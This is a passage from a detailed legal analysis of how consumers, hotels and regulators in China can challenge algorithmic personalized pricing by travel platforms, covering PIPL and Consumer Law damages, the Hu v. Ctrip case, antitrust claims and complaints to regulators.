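Under Article 69 of the PIPL, the court can base damages on either the individual's loss or the business's gain from the infringement. The gain may be smaller than the loss. If the platform keeps 15 per cent of each sale, it gains 12 yuan from an 80-yuan overcharge and the hotel receives the other 68, so the traveller would do better to claim her loss.

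The platform's gain is a more useful measure than the customer's loss when every price is personal and nobody can identify a neutral one. Suppose the platform's own tests show that its loyalty model brought in an extra 3 million yuan over 100,000 bookings by regular customers. The average gain is 30 yuan per booking, and a court could award the customer that amount without working out what a neutral system would have charged. She almost certainly can't claim the full 3 million, because Article 69 compensates an individual for the misuse of her own data.

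When both figures are hard to determine, the court sets the sum itself. No minimum applies, and the court may well choose a small amount. An overcharge is easy to determine when the receipt and reference price are clear, so she cannot ask the court to set a sum merely because 80 yuan seems too little.

The SPC's older rules on online infringements of personality rights, such as privacy and reputation, let a court count the reasonable cost of investigating and collecting evidence as part of the loss. Personal information appears in the same book of the Civil Code as those rights, so she can argue that the notary's fee is recoverable. The platform will answer that her complaint is about a price rather than a personality right.

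### Three times the price, or 500 yuan

Under Article 55 of the Consumer Law, a business that commits fraud must pay punitive damages if the consumer requests them. These are three times the price of the goods or the fee for the service, with a minimum of 500 yuan, and are paid in addition to compensation for the consumer's loss.

Article 55 does not define fraud. The SPC's 2022 interpretation of the Civil Code does, and a court would normally start from that definition. Applied to a price, it has four elements:

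1. The business made a false statement, or concealed a fact that it had a duty to disclose.
2. It did so deliberately.
3. The customer was mistaken as a result.
4. The mistake led the customer to buy on those terms.

The second element removes much of the benefit of suing under the PIPL. Article 69 presumes fault, which includes carelessness, but it does not presume an intention to deceive. If the platform can plausibly blame a faulty update, the traveller may recover her 80 yuan but lose the claim for punitive damages.

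The third element can defeat the fraud claim of a customer who tests prices. If she films her friend's phone showing 500 yuan and then books at 580 for evidence, she already knows about the difference and is not mistaken. That booking helps to prove how the platform sets prices, but the fraud claim should rest on one she made before she knew. The platform could even dispute her ordinary loss on the test booking, since she could have let her friend book at the lower price.

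The 500-yuan minimum matters most when the sum at stake is very small. In Liu Quan's case against the company behind Meituan, Liu paid 4.1 yuan for delivery, while another user who ordered the same meal 13 minutes later paid 3.1 yuan, the lawyer Yue Shenshan told Huanqiu in 2021. The court held that Liu had to prove price fraud and that the one-yuan difference did not prove it.

If the app had told Liu that everyone paid the same fee at that hour, while its operator had deliberately added one yuan for regular customers, he would recover one yuan in tort. Under Article 55, three times the fee is 12.30 yuan, which is below the 500-yuan minimum, so he would receive 500 yuan plus the one-yuan refund, or 501 yuan in total.

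If he had ordered lunch on 40 days, he would no doubt ask for 40 minimum payments, or 20,000 yuan. Article 55 does not address repeated purchases. Each order is a separate contract, which supports his claim, but a judge might regard 20,000 yuan as excessive for a loss of 40 yuan and treat the orders as one course of dealing.

A seller can also promise more compensation than the statute requires. In one case, a livestream seller had offered tenfold compensation for fakes, and the court made it pay 10,000 yuan for a bracelet that cost 1,000. The same reasoning should apply to a platform that advertises "ten times the difference if you find it cheaper". A customer can claim under such a promise in contract without proving fraud.

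### The rule on fake celebrity endorsements

The Opinions mention punitive damages right after the pricing provision, in a sentence about sellers who use AI to fake a celebrity's recommendation of their goods. 央视新闻 reports that courts will support a consumer's claim for punitive damages if such an endorsement amounts to fraud. Someone who pays 300 yuan for a face cream because an AI-generated actor praised it could recover the 300 yuan and another 900. Fraud is fairly easy to establish in such a case because the real actor never said those words and the seller knew it.

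The pricing provision refers only to "corresponding tort liability", while the SPC provides for punitive damages for fraudulent endorsements. It used a third wording for carmakers and dealers that exaggerate what an automated car can do, saying that consumers may seek "civil liability" under the Civil Code and the Consumer Law. A platform can therefore argue that the SPC chose each remedy carefully and left punitive damages out of pricing cases. Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* makes the same distinction in English, with "damages" for pricing and punitive damages for fraudulent endorsements.

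This argument is weaker than it seems. The rule on endorsements applies only if there is fraud, and Article 55 already gives consumers punitive damages for fraud. The rule therefore confirms an existing remedy, and the previous sentence cannot repeal that remedy by failing to mention it. A more plausible explanation for why the two sentences differ is that a fake endorsement is nearly always a lie, while a personalized price often involves no false statement.

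A claimant should still plead Article 55 separately. If she relies only on the pricing provision, she has asked for compensation in tort, and the judge has no reason to consider anything more.

### Whether a hidden price difference is fraud

The platform's best defence is that it quoted 580 yuan, charged 580 yuan and supplied the room. The traveller knew what she was paying, and sellers do not ordinarily have to tell each customer what the others paid.

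The consumer can respond by citing Article 9 of the 2024 consumer regulations, which bars businesses from charging different prices on equal conditions without consumers' knowledge. She can argue that, because a business must tell her before charging such prices, it has a duty of disclosure, and its deliberate silence is concealment in the legal sense. The PIPL's transparency requirement supports this argument if the business used her data to set the price.

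That step is reasonable, but a court need not take it. A business can break a pricing rule without committing fraud, just as it can break a labelling rule by mistake. The traveller also has to show that the silence affected her decision. This fourth element is satisfied if she would otherwise have checked another account or app, but doubtful if she would have paid 580 anyway because every other hotel cost 600.

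The case is much stronger if the platform has also said something false that anyone can check. For example, it might promise members 15 per cent off and then charge them more than the public price, or advertise the "lowest price today" while showing another customer a lower one. Hiding part of what the customer is buying is close to making a false claim. China Services Info's *Consumers reminded to exercise caution while making online bookings* describes the case of a Mr Wang, who sued a platform for deceiving him after learning that his air ticket had cost more than on the airline's own website. The court found that the platform had added other services to the ticket without clearly telling him.

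It is still unclear whether a platform commits fraud if it simply doesn't tell customers about their profiles. Because fraud has a high standard of proof, many judges would probably refuse punitive damages in such a case unless internal documents showed that the platform meant to keep regular customers from finding out.

### Hu v. Ctrip

The best-known award for an overcharge by a travel platform went to a Ctrip "diamond member" surnamed Hu. In July 2020 she booked a hotel room through Ctrip's app for 2,889 yuan. According to EqualOcean's *Trip's Unbridled Behavior*, she found when she checked out that the hotel's own price was 1,377.63 yuan. Ctrip agreed to refund only part of the difference, and she sued.

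The Keqiao District People's Court in Shaoxing, Zhejiang province, ruled for her in July 2021. Qu's *Trip.com ordered to make exception to privacy policy in lawsuit* reports that the court found price discrimination. Ctrip lost again in the Shaoxing Intermediate People's Court on 4 January 2022. Caixin's *Trip.com Loses Lawsuit Over Undisclosed Third-Party Bookings* (2022) describes the case as a fraud lawsuit that Ctrip's parent company lost because it had not told the customer that the room came from a third-party agent on its platform. The court also criticised the company for allowing price gouging on the platform.

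Caixin gives the total as 6,045.48 yuan, which matches the following calculation:

| Item | Yuan |
|---|---|
| Price that Hu paid | 2,889.00 |
| Hotel's own price | 1,377.63 |
| Overcharge | 1,511.37 |
| Three times the overcharge | 4,534.11 |
| Overcharge plus three times the overcharge | 6,045.48 |

The court must therefore have applied the multiple to the overcharge, not the whole price. Three times the whole price would have been 8,667 yuan, bringing the total to 10,178.37 yuan. The OECD's *Ctrip Penalized for AI-Driven Price Discrimination Against Loyal Customer* (2021), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says only "triple compensation", which could refer to either amount.

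The appeal seems to have changed the award little. Caixin reports that the higher court upheld the July decision. Chinese press reports at the time put the first award at 4,777.48 yuan, consisting of the same 4,534.11 yuan plus 243.37 yuan that Ctrip had not yet refunded. The two totals differ by 1,268 yuan, which is exactly the amount of Ctrip's partial refund, so the higher figure probably comes from counting the refund differently rather than from a tougher penalty. In both versions the court tripled the full overcharge, so the partial refund did not reduce the punitive part.

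The case is a weaker precedent on algorithms than its fame suggests. Hu's price was too high compared with the hotel's price, not with the price another customer saw, and the agent might have added the same markup for everyone. According to Caixin, the fraud was hiding who was selling the room, and a court could find that without knowing anything about Hu's profile. A customer cannot assume she would win in the same way if she can show only that a platform charged regular customers more, and not that it made a false statement about the seller or left one out.

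### The whole price or only the overcharge

Article 55 refers to the price of the goods or the fee for the service, which most naturally means the full amount. Other courts have calculated damages from the full price in cases against travel companies.

Shine's *Traveler cheated by Ctrip* reports that a customer surnamed Han paid 920 yuan in 2015 for a flight from Dali to Kunming. The ticket included a second flight, from Kunming to Lijiang, that Ctrip had not mentioned. Because Han did not take it, Ctrip was able to collect a 370-yuan refund from the airline. A Shanghai court ordered Ctrip to pay three times the ticket price. Xinhua's *China's accommodation website sued for misleading hotel ads* (2017) reports that a Beijing court ordered the booking site eLong to pay three times a customer's booking fee because three hotels it had advertised as five-star were not.

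| Case | What the customer did not know | Amount tripled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu v. Ctrip | A third-party agent was selling the room | Overcharge of 1,511.37 yuan | 4,534.11 yuan |
| Han v. Ctrip | The ticket included a second flight | Whole price of 920 yuan | 2,760 yuan |
| Customer v. eLong | The hotels were not five-star | Whole fee of 35,220 yuan | 105,660 yuan |

Applying the multiple to whatever part of the price the fraud affected would explain the outcomes for eLong's customer, who did not get the standard of hotel he paid for, and for Hu, who got her room but paid too much. It fits Han's case less well, because he took the flight he wanted and only the second leg was hidden. If the court had tripled just the 370 yuan, Han would have received 1,110.

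A platform facing a pricing claim will cite Hu to base damages on the overcharge, and a consumer should cite the wording of Article 55 to base them on the whole price. Three times the traveller's 80 yuan overcharge is 240 yuan, so she would receive the 500 yuan minimum plus the overcharge, or 580 yuan. Three times the whole price is 1,740 yuan, which would bring her total to 1,820 yuan. For Liu's delivery fee, both methods give less than 500 yuan, so the minimum applies either way.

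### Orders about data and future prices

A refund does not stop a platform from overcharging the same traveller again. Tort liability in Chinese law also includes orders to stop an infringement, so the "corresponding tort liability" in the pricing provision need not be limited to money.

Besides awarding a refund, the first court in Hu's case ordered Ctrip either to let Hu use its services without agreeing to its privacy policy and service agreement or to stop collecting unnecessary personal information, Qu reports. The order protected only Hu, though Qu notes that it could lead to lawsuits that force changes for all users. It is unclear whether the order survived the appeal.

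The court made that order before the PIPL took effect. A claimant today has a firmer basis for seeking one, because Article 16 forbids a business from refusing service to someone who withholds consent, unless it needs the data to provide the service. A hotel platform needs a guest's name and dates, but not a score for how rarely she compares prices.

Courts already distinguish between sharing customer data to provide a service and sharing it for marketing. A casebook from Shenzhen's justice bureau describes a lawsuit in the Guangzhou Internet Court by a customer surnamed Wang, who had booked a foreign hotel through an international chain's app. The court accepted that the chain had to send his data abroad to make the booking. But it held the chain liable in tort for also passing the data to another company for marketing without properly informing him or getting his separate consent.

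Courts can also order a business to delete personal data. In 2021 an appeal court in Hangzhou ordered a wildlife park to delete a visitor's facial and fingerprint data. Article 47 of the PIPL requires deletion when the business no longer needs the data, the person withdraws consent, or the handling was unlawful. But the E-Commerce Law makes platforms keep transaction records for at least three years, so the traveller cannot have her recent bookings erased. She can ask the court to stop the platform from using them to set prices. She should secure the logs before she demands any deletion, or she may destroy her own evidence.

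An option to see prices without profiling would probably help her most. An order simply to stop discriminating is hard to enforce because she can't see whether the platform has obeyed. With a switch in the app, she can compare prices with profiling on and off. No reported judgment has ordered a pricing platform to provide one. Turning profiling off may not always help, because a customer whose profile earns him coupons, as Mr Yang's may have done after his long absence, would lose them.

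Urgent orders are poorly suited to pricing disputes. Article 8 of the Opinions covers injunctions against infringements of personality rights, and Liu reports that the example given at the press conference was a fake sexual video of the victim. The applicant must show that delay would cause harm that is hard to repair, but a platform can repay 80 yuan at any time. The leak of a detailed personal profile might qualify, but that would be a privacy case, not a pricing dispute.

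### Whether the lawsuit is worth its cost

The court fee is the smallest obstacle. A money claim of up to 10,000 yuan costs 50 yuan to file, or 25 yuan under the simplified procedure, and the loser normally pays. A claim classed as an infringement of personality rights costs between 100 and 500 yuan. Asking for an order about data can also take the case out of the small-claims procedure, which is for simple money claims and does not allow appeals. The traveller may therefore have to choose between a quick refund and a slower attempt to change how the platform treats her.

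The larger costs are evidence and time, and each side usually pays its own lawyer. Suppose she uses no lawyer or notary and still loses 400 yuan that she cannot recover, mostly from missed working hours.

| Outcome if she wins | Award | Chance of success needed to cover 400 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 80 | Cannot cover it |
| Fraud, with the multiple on the overcharge | 580 | 69 per cent |
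| Fraud, with the multiple on the whole price | 1,820 | 22 per cent |

Even 22 per cent may be optimistic, given the standard of proof for fraud and Wen and Zhu's finding that successful consumer claims are extremely rare. If a lawyer charged 3,000 yuan, every row would show a loss. Suing looks more worthwhile for someone who overpaid by 1,500 yuan, as Hu did, or who has a written promise about the price. For most others, the sensible first step is a complaint that quotes Article 55 and asks for a refund, because defending the case would also cost the platform more than 500 yuan.

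If few customers sue, damages are small compared with the revenue from higher prices. If the platform adds 80 yuan to each of a million bookings, it and its hotels take in an extra 80 million yuan. If one customer in 10,000 sues, and they all prove fraud and receive 1,820 yuan each, the awards total 182,000 yuan.

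## Using competition law against a pricing algorithm

The Opinions contain one sentence on competition law, in Article 2, where the SPC tells courts to regulate monopoly and unfair competition that businesses carry out with AI. The sentence comes under the principle of supporting innovation, beside equal opportunities to develop AI and equal protection for small and medium-sized businesses. So the SPC was probably thinking more of companies shut out of a market than of travellers who overpay for a hotel room.

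The SPC's outline of the 24 articles lists no other provision on competition. The preamble mentions the Anti-Unfair Competition Law but not the Anti-Monopoly Law. This is probably because the part on intellectual property covers the use of data, and Chinese companies often sue over copied data under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. A separate SPC text on antitrust lawsuits took effect on 1 July 2024 (the 2024 interpretation). Unlike the Opinions, it is a formal judicial interpretation.

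### Suing a dominant platform

Item 6 of Article 22 of the Anti-Monopoly Law forbids a business with a dominant market position to treat customers whose conditions are equal differently in price or other terms without a proper reason. The claimant has to define the market, prove that the business dominates it and show the different treatment. The business has to prove that it had a proper reason.

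An individual consumer can bring this claim without waiting for SAMR to act. Article 60 makes a business liable for losses that its monopolistic conduct causes to "others", and the 2024 interpretation includes natural persons as possible claimants. The customer surnamed Li who compared three ride-hailing accounts lost in two courts, but neither court's reported reasons concerned the right to sue. The main procedural drawback is that antitrust cases start in an intermediate court or a specialised intellectual property court, rather than the local court that would hear a tort claim for 80 yuan.

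To define the market, a court looks at what customers would buy instead of the product in question. It can ask whether a single company controlling every seller in the proposed market would profit from a small but lasting price increase, usually of 5 to 10 per cent. Suppose such a company controls all online hotel bookings and sells 1,000 rooms a night at 500 yuan each. Each room costs it 400 yuan, so it makes a nightly profit of 100,000 yuan. If it raises the price to 525 yuan, it can lose up to 200 bookings a night before its profit falls below that level. If only 100 customers switch to phoning hotels directly, the increase is profitable, and online booking is a separate market. If 300 switch, profit falls to 87,500 yuan, and the market has to include phone bookings.

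The definition of the market matters because the law presumes that a business with at least half of a market is dominant, unless the business proves otherwise. A platform with 56 per cent of online hotel bookings is presumed dominant if the market is online bookings. If the market is all hotel bookings, and only half of those are made online, the platform's share is 28 per cent and the traveller cannot rely on the presumption.

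Under the 2024 interpretation, a claimant who has direct evidence of dominance need not prove the exact limits of the market. She would still need an economist to establish that evidence, for example by showing that the platform kept its prices clearly above the competitive level for years and lost hardly any users, in a market with little competition and no new entrants.

The surcharge does not by itself prove dominance, because a platform with real competitors can also charge its regular customers 80 yuan extra. Those customers may pay because they do not check other platforms, and a platform with a tenth of the market can profit from that habit.

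### Whether harm to one buyer is enough

If a dominant flour mill charges one bakery ten per cent more than another, the first bakery may lose customers to the second, so the mill has distorted competition between them. When a platform charges one tourist 80 yuan more than another, she is worse off, but because tourists do not compete with each other, it is much harder to identify a market in which competition has changed.

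Li lost in the court of first instance because of this problem. Under the 2024 interpretation, the test for different treatment still includes the effect on competition, though courts can consider harm to consumers when they assess that effect. According to Jiao, personal pricing may break the Anti-Monopoly Law if it clearly exploits the customers who are willing to pay most, or if it clearly shuts competitors out of a market further up or down the supply chain. For example, a dominant hotel platform that also sells package tours could shut out independent tour operators by charging them more for rooms than its own tour business pays.

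The traveller's complaint is about exploitation. She would need evidence that the platform systematically overcharged regular customers, because a court is unlikely to see "clear" exploitation in one booking. Jiao also mentions the ban on unfairly high prices in item 1 of Article 22. The ban doesn't require a comparison with another customer, so it could apply to a dominant platform that overcharged everybody. But the judge would have to decide what a fair price was, perhaps from the platform's costs or prices in a more competitive market.

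If the claim gets this far, the platform has to prove a proper reason, such as a new-customer offer or a difference in cost.

The SPC has also recently told judges to use suitable legal and economic tests so that they do not treat ordinary pricing as an antitrust violation, and any platform facing a claim under item 6 will quote that instruction. PYMNTS's *China's Top Court Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Push* (2026), which relays a China Daily report, covers the instruction and six antitrust cases that the SPC published on 10 September 2026, three days after the Opinions. Some of the cases concern discriminatory treatment and unfair pricing by dominant companies, but in industries such as cement, vehicle inspection and piped steam, not online platforms.

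### The clause on algorithms

The second paragraph of Article 22, added in 2022, forbids dominant businesses from using data, algorithms, technology or platform rules to commit the listed abuses. It does not create a new kind of abuse or relax any of the conditions above. Its main use is to rebut the excuse that a machine set the price.

The clause covers more than prices. Fu Lin's *人工智能时代平台算法滥用行为及其反垄断规制* (付林, 2025) discusses algorithmic price discrimination alongside "self-preferencing", in which a platform uses its algorithm to send more customers to its own products. A hotel platform could do both by showing a regular customer its own expensive rooms first and placing a cheaper independent hotel on page six. A claimant would still have to prove dominance under Article 22 for either practice.

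### How the pricing provision differs

As Xinhua reports them, the conditions of the Opinions' pricing provision do not mention a market or a dominant position. A 40-room hotel can therefore be liable for using an algorithm to charge regular guests more. For most consumers, the provision's main advantage over antitrust law is that they do not need economic evidence.

| Question | Pricing provision | Article 22, item 6 |
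|---|---|---|
| Must the business be dominant? | No | Yes, and the claimant has to prove it |
| Must it have used an algorithm? | Yes | No |
| Does the effect on competition matter? | No | Yes |
| Who proves a good reason for the difference? | Probably the business | The business |
| Can the claimant recover lawyers' and economists' fees? | Usually not lawyers' fees | The court may add reasonable costs to the damages |
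| Where does the case start? | Normally a local court | An intermediate or intellectual property court |

The two tests also approach "unreasonable" differently. 封面新闻's *依法规制大数据杀熟等行为* (2026) lists three factors for judging whether treatment is unreasonable under the Opinions: whether it substantially restricted or harmed consumers' rights to information, free choice and fair dealing; whether the business set individual terms using data such as preferences, willingness or ability to pay, and browsing records; and whether it breached good faith and business ethics. The provision's wording, as reported by Xinhua and the state broadcaster, doesn't include these factors, so they may come from an explanation of the provision rather than its text.

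If judges use these factors, their approach will differ greatly from antitrust law. The first and third factors concern how the business treated the buyer, so secrecy counts heavily against the business. Article 22 covers only dominant platforms, and they could break it even if they announced a loyalty surcharge on the front page. The second factor is closer to antitrust practice, because under the platform guidelines, habits and preferences already don't justify a different price.

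Wang describes a similar change across the major economies, from antitrust cases after the event to consumer and data rules that apply in advance. Wang still wants antitrust, consumer and data law to work together. That seems right, because some pricing practices harm buyers even when they all pay the same price.

### The Trip.com decision

In the largest recent example, SAMR penalised Trip.com Group, which runs Ctrip, on 25 July 2026 for abusing its dominant position in online hotel booking services in China. According to *滥用市场支配地位实施垄断行为 携程被罚没51.79亿元* (付, 2026), SAMR fined the group 3.521 billion yuan, or 7.5 per cent of its 2025 sales in China, and confiscated another 1.658 billion yuan in illegal gains. The group also had to return 122 million yuan that it had deducted from hotels' deposits.

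The case began with complaints from hotels. According to Xinhua, SAMR received many of them in 2025, and regulators in Guizhou province and the city of Zhengzhou summoned Ctrip that August and September. SAMR opened its own investigation in January 2026 and found that Ctrip had committed two kinds of abuse since 2020. Ctrip gave its "special" hotels the most traffic on condition that they did not work with rival platforms. It forced other hotels to give it the lowest price online, and when software found a cheaper room elsewhere, Ctrip used tools such as a "price adjustment assistant" to cut the price on its own site. Hotels that resisted could lose traffic, their status on the platform or part of their deposit.

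"Gold" hotels had to be at least 20 yuan or 5 per cent cheaper on Ctrip than on other platforms. If such a hotel lists a room on Ctrip at 500 yuan and pays 15 per cent commission, it keeps 425 yuan. A rival platform that charges 8 per cent could sell the room for 462 yuan and leave the hotel the same amount. Under the 20-yuan version of the rule, the hotel must either raise the price on the rival platform to 520 yuan, or cut the Ctrip price to 442 yuan and lose about 49 yuan on each Ctrip booking. The first choice is more attractive to the hotel, but the rival's customers then pay 58 yuan more than they need to, and the rival gains no business from its lower commission.

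None of this depends on who the traveller is. Ctrip may show everybody 500 yuan while the rival's app shows everybody 520. SAMR relied on items 4 and 5 of Article 22, which cover exclusive dealing and unreasonable conditions, and not on item 6. Wang noted before the decision that the investigation also touched on "big data killing the familiar", but SAMR's published findings include nothing on charging customers different prices. SAMR's big fines on Alibaba and Meituan in 2021 were also for exclusive dealing. Its best-known platform cases therefore provide little guidance on the traveller's problem.

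SAMR's findings against Ctrip help with two parts of a customer's claim under item 6. They support suing the platform as the operator, because a platform that changes hotel prices with its own tools cannot easily tell a court that the hotel set them. They may also help prove dominance. Under the 2024 interpretation, a claimant can rely on the basic facts in an antitrust decision once a court has upheld it or the time for challenging it in court has run out, unless the company has evidence strong enough to disprove them. The time limit for a challenge is normally six months, which would end in late January 2027. A customer who sued Ctrip after that date could probably use SAMR's findings on the market and on dominance, but would still have to prove the different treatment. The findings also concern hotels, not flights.

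A court challenge looks unlikely. Global Times' *China's top market regulator fines Trip.com 5.179b yuan for abusing its dominance* (2026) reports that Trip.com accepted the decision and promised to comply. According to China Daily's *Trip.com pledges raft of correctives after China market ruling* (2026), the company also said it would end exclusive arrangements and lowest-price demands. SAMR is to supervise the changes. Yicai Global's *Trip.Com Posts USD361 Net Loss in Second Quarter* (17 September) reports that the penalty turned a quarterly profit of 2.7 billion yuan into a loss of 2.4 billion.

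SAMR also used investigative powers that a private claimant does not have. It inspected the company's premises, collected evidence from rival platforms and many hotels, and analysed the algorithms. Experts in China Daily's *Trip.com hit with massive fine, penalty* (2026) see the case as moving scrutiny from explicit exclusivity agreements to algorithms and traffic allocation. Personal pricing would be a natural next subject for the same methods, though SAMR has not announced such a case.

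### When antitrust law is the better choice

Hotels have the clearest reason to use competition law. In the example above, a gold hotel that cut its Ctrip price to 442 yuan would lose 49,000 yuan over 1,000 bookings. SAMR's order returned the deducted deposits but did not compensate hotels for profits lost through forced price cuts. Neither the Consumer Law nor the PIPL helps a hotel much, because it is not a consumer and its complaint does not concern personal data. Its loss may also be large enough to justify an economist's fee.

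A consumer might choose antitrust law if a dominant platform overcharged everyone, because the pricing provision applies only when customers are treated differently. It would not cover a uniform price of 580 yuan. The rival platform's customers in the Ctrip example are in a similar position. They could argue that Ctrip's rule added 58 yuan to their price, but they would have to show that the hotel would otherwise have passed the lower commission on to them.

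Competition law is also useful when a platform discloses its pricing. If a dominant platform tells the traveller that regular customers pay more, her claim under Article 9 of the 2024 consumer regulations becomes weak, but the competition rule in Article 22 still applies. This would matter most where customers cannot switch to another platform, for example if one platform sells nearly all the rooms in a mountain resort.

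For an ordinary overcharge of 80 yuan, antitrust law is a poor choice even against Ctrip. The Anti-Monopoly Law gives private claimants no punitive damages, and the chance of recovering an economist's fee helps little because the claimant has to pay it first and may lose. She could plead an antitrust claim alongside her other claim, but that would take a simple dispute to a higher court.

### Software that brings competitors' prices together

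Besides letting one seller charge customers different prices, pricing software can lead several sellers to stop competing and settle on the same high price. Suppose three hotels near a railway station each charge 500 yuan. They all buy the same pricing tool, and each lets the supplier see its unsold rooms and future bookings, which competitors would normally keep from one another. The tool recommends 560 yuan to all three, and every guest, new or regular, now pays 60 yuan more. The pricing provision doesn't help these guests, because each hotel charges them all the same price.

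Such cases fall under the rules on monopoly agreements. Article 17 of the Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors to agree to fix or change prices, and SAMR's 2023 rules apply this ban to competitors who agree on an algorithm for calculating prices. None of the hotels has to be dominant, and under the 2024 interpretation, a claimant who alleges price fixing does not have to provide evidence of the relevant market. Article 19 also forbids anyone to organise such an agreement or give it substantial help. A software supplier is hard to hold liable under the pricing provision, but it is an obvious defendant under Article 19 if it knowingly coordinated the three hotels.

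Proving an agreement is difficult when nobody signed one. The law also covers concerted practices, in which competitors coordinate without a formal agreement. Under the 2024 interpretation, a claimant can start with evidence that the competitors behaved alike, and that they communicated or that the structure of the market makes coordination likely. If this evidence makes coordination fairly probable, the competitors have to explain their conduct. Three simultaneous rises to 560 yuan, together with the shared booking data, might be enough. The hotels could answer that a trade fair had filled the district that week, but this would not explain why the price stayed at 560 yuan for the rest of the year.

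Copying a competitor's public price is normally lawful if the seller decides to do so independently. The 2021 platform guidelines expressly exclude such price-following from concerted practices. A hotel can therefore program its software to match the cheapest room across the street. The law is less clear when two hotels use self-learning programs and both programs learn to stop cutting prices because the other immediately matches every cut. The effect on guests may be the same as if the hotels had secretly agreed on prices, but nobody at either hotel has communicated with the other.

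Qi (戚), Cai (蔡) and Zhang (张), in *数字平台智能算法的反竞争效应研究* (2021), separate active from passive algorithmic collusion. They consider active collusion illegal in itself, but want authorities to judge passive collusion cautiously, by weighing its effects. For price discrimination, they ask whether the business has market power and caused substantial harm. The active-passive distinction suits the two hotel programs well enough in theory, but in practice the parties would argue about whether the developers knew what the programs were likely to learn. The evidence would be in the same inaccessible records as in any other pricing case.

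### Whether equal prices encourage collusion

Rules against personal pricing may encourage tacit collusion, which is coordination without an agreement. An HKU Business School article warns that requiring complete price fairness can backfire in this way, at consumers' expense. It compares China's travel rules with a British ban, in force since 2022, on charging customers who renew home or car insurance more than new ones. The policies have similar aims, but their economic effects may differ greatly because different travel platforms often sell the same hotel room.

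Suppose, for example, that two platforms each sell 1,000 rooms at 500 yuan, and each room costs them 400 yuan. If Platform A can offer 470 yuan to its rival's customers alone, and 300 of them switch, its profit rises from 100,000 to 121,000 yuan. If it has to charge everyone the same price, its own 1,000 customers also get the discount, and its profit falls to 91,000 yuan (1,300 rooms at a margin of 70 yuan). Under equal pricing, Platform A therefore has no reason to undercut its rival, and both platforms can stay at 500 yuan without discussing it.

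That is a serious argument against banning all price differences, but China has no such ban. The pricing provision covers only unreasonable differences. In this example, the offer that breaks the collusion is a new-customer discount, which regulators and at least one court have accepted. Platform A could therefore advertise the 470-yuan price within the rules. The risk of collusion would grow if judges became so strict about these discounts that platforms stopped offering them.

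### The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law

The Anti-Unfair Competition Law is the competition statute the Opinions name, but it is the least useful to an overcharged customer. The legislature revised it in June 2025, effective 15 October that year. Article 13 forbids businesses from using data, algorithms, technology or platform rules to obstruct or damage other businesses' online products and services. Yicai's *惩治利用AI引流等新型不正当竞争* (2026) describes the clause as a ban on technical interference with services that others lawfully provide.

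For example, one of nine unfair-competition cases that 最高人民法院 (2026) published two days after the Opinions involved a browser that rebuilt the pages of a novel-reading website, removed the login and subscription buttons, and added its own paid features. A Beijing court ordered the browser's company to pay 1.1 million yuan. Adding 80 yuan to a regular customer's hotel bill is different because it doesn't stop any other company's app from working.

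Article 14 deals with platform pricing mostly from the merchant's side. A platform may not force merchants, openly or in effect, to follow its pricing rules and sell below cost in a way that disrupts competition. Suppose a bowl of noodles costs a restaurant 14 yuan to make and deliver, and a delivery platform threatens to hide the restaurant unless it charges 11. The restaurant loses 3 yuan on each bowl, while the customer benefits from the low price. If an algorithm offers the 11-yuan price only to people who rarely order, a regular customer who pays 16 may have a claim under the pricing provision, but Article 14 protects the restaurant.

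Consumers also have trouble suing under this law, because its sentence on lawsuits gives the right to sue to businesses whose interests have been harmed. A consumer could still try, since the law's definition of unfair competition includes harm to consumers and its liability clause covers damage to "others". Companies brought all nine of the SPC's cases, and none is about prices. In one, delivery platforms sued the seller of a device that let riders grab orders faster than they could by hand. According to Yicai, the Guangzhou court found that the device harmed consumers and restaurants as well as the platforms, but the 3 million yuan in damages went to the platforms.

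A rival platform could make more use of the law, which also bans false and misleading advertising. If Ctrip advertised "the same low price for everyone" while charging regular customers more, a competitor that lost bookings could sue over the advertisement. A customer misled by the advertisement would have to bring her own claim under the Consumer Law.

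## Going to regulators and prosecutors, and what businesses must record

The traveller can complain to a regulator for free, without first working out how the algorithm set her price. The regulator can inspect the platform's systems and act on behalf of everybody who overpaid. But its job is to enforce public rules, so it may fine the platform without getting her 80 yuan back.

### Where to complain

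Three agencies wrote the platform pricing rules, but a customer will normally deal with only two of them, the market regulator (SAMR) and the internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China). SAMR and its local offices have enforced price law since a government reorganisation in 2018, and they also enforce most of the Consumer Law and the E-Commerce Law. The Cyberspace Administration leads on personal data and algorithms. The third agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, makes price policy.

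| Suspected breach | Who acts | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading price (Price Law, Article 14) | Market regulator | Order refunds, confiscate illegal gains and fine up to five times those gains, or 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if there were none |
| Tailored search results with no neutral alternative (E-Commerce Law, Article 18) | Market regulator | Order correction, confiscate illegal gains and fine up to 500,000 yuan |
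| Unreasonable price set with personal data (PIPL, Article 24) | Internet regulator | Order correction and confiscate illegal gains; fine up to 1 million yuan for refusing to correct, and up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover in serious cases |
| Failure to file an algorithm (2022 rules on recommendation algorithms) | Internet regulator | Warn and order correction; fine 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for refusal or in serious cases |

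The Price Law also bans price discrimination, but the ban dates from 1997 and protects only "other operators" trading on equal terms. A hotel could therefore rely on it against a supplier, but a traveller could not. To act on the traveller's complaint, the market regulator needs another ground, such as a misleading discount or the 2024 ban on price differences that consumers do not know about. In July 2021 SAMR proposed a specific fine for platforms that used data to charge customers different prices without a good reason. The fine would be 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the previous year's sales, or 40 to 200 million yuan for a platform with sales of 40 billion. In 2026 SAMR was still revising the Price Law.

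The traveller can reach the market regulator through its 12315 hotline or website. She should separately file a complaint (投诉), which asks the regulator to mediate her dispute, and a report (举报), which asks it to investigate a breach. Under the Consumer Law, the regulator has seven working days to deal with a complaint and tell her what it has done. Many companies would rather repay 80 yuan than argue, but the platform can refuse to settle in mediation.

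An investigation can get customers refunds without a lawsuit. If customers overpaid because a business broke price law, the State Council's provisions on price penalties require the regulator to order the business to refund them by a deadline. If the business cannot find the customers, it must advertise for them. Suppose a platform that sells rooms itself used a false discount to overcharge guests by 80 yuan on each of a million bookings. It could have to return 80 million yuan and pay a fine of up to 400 million yuan.

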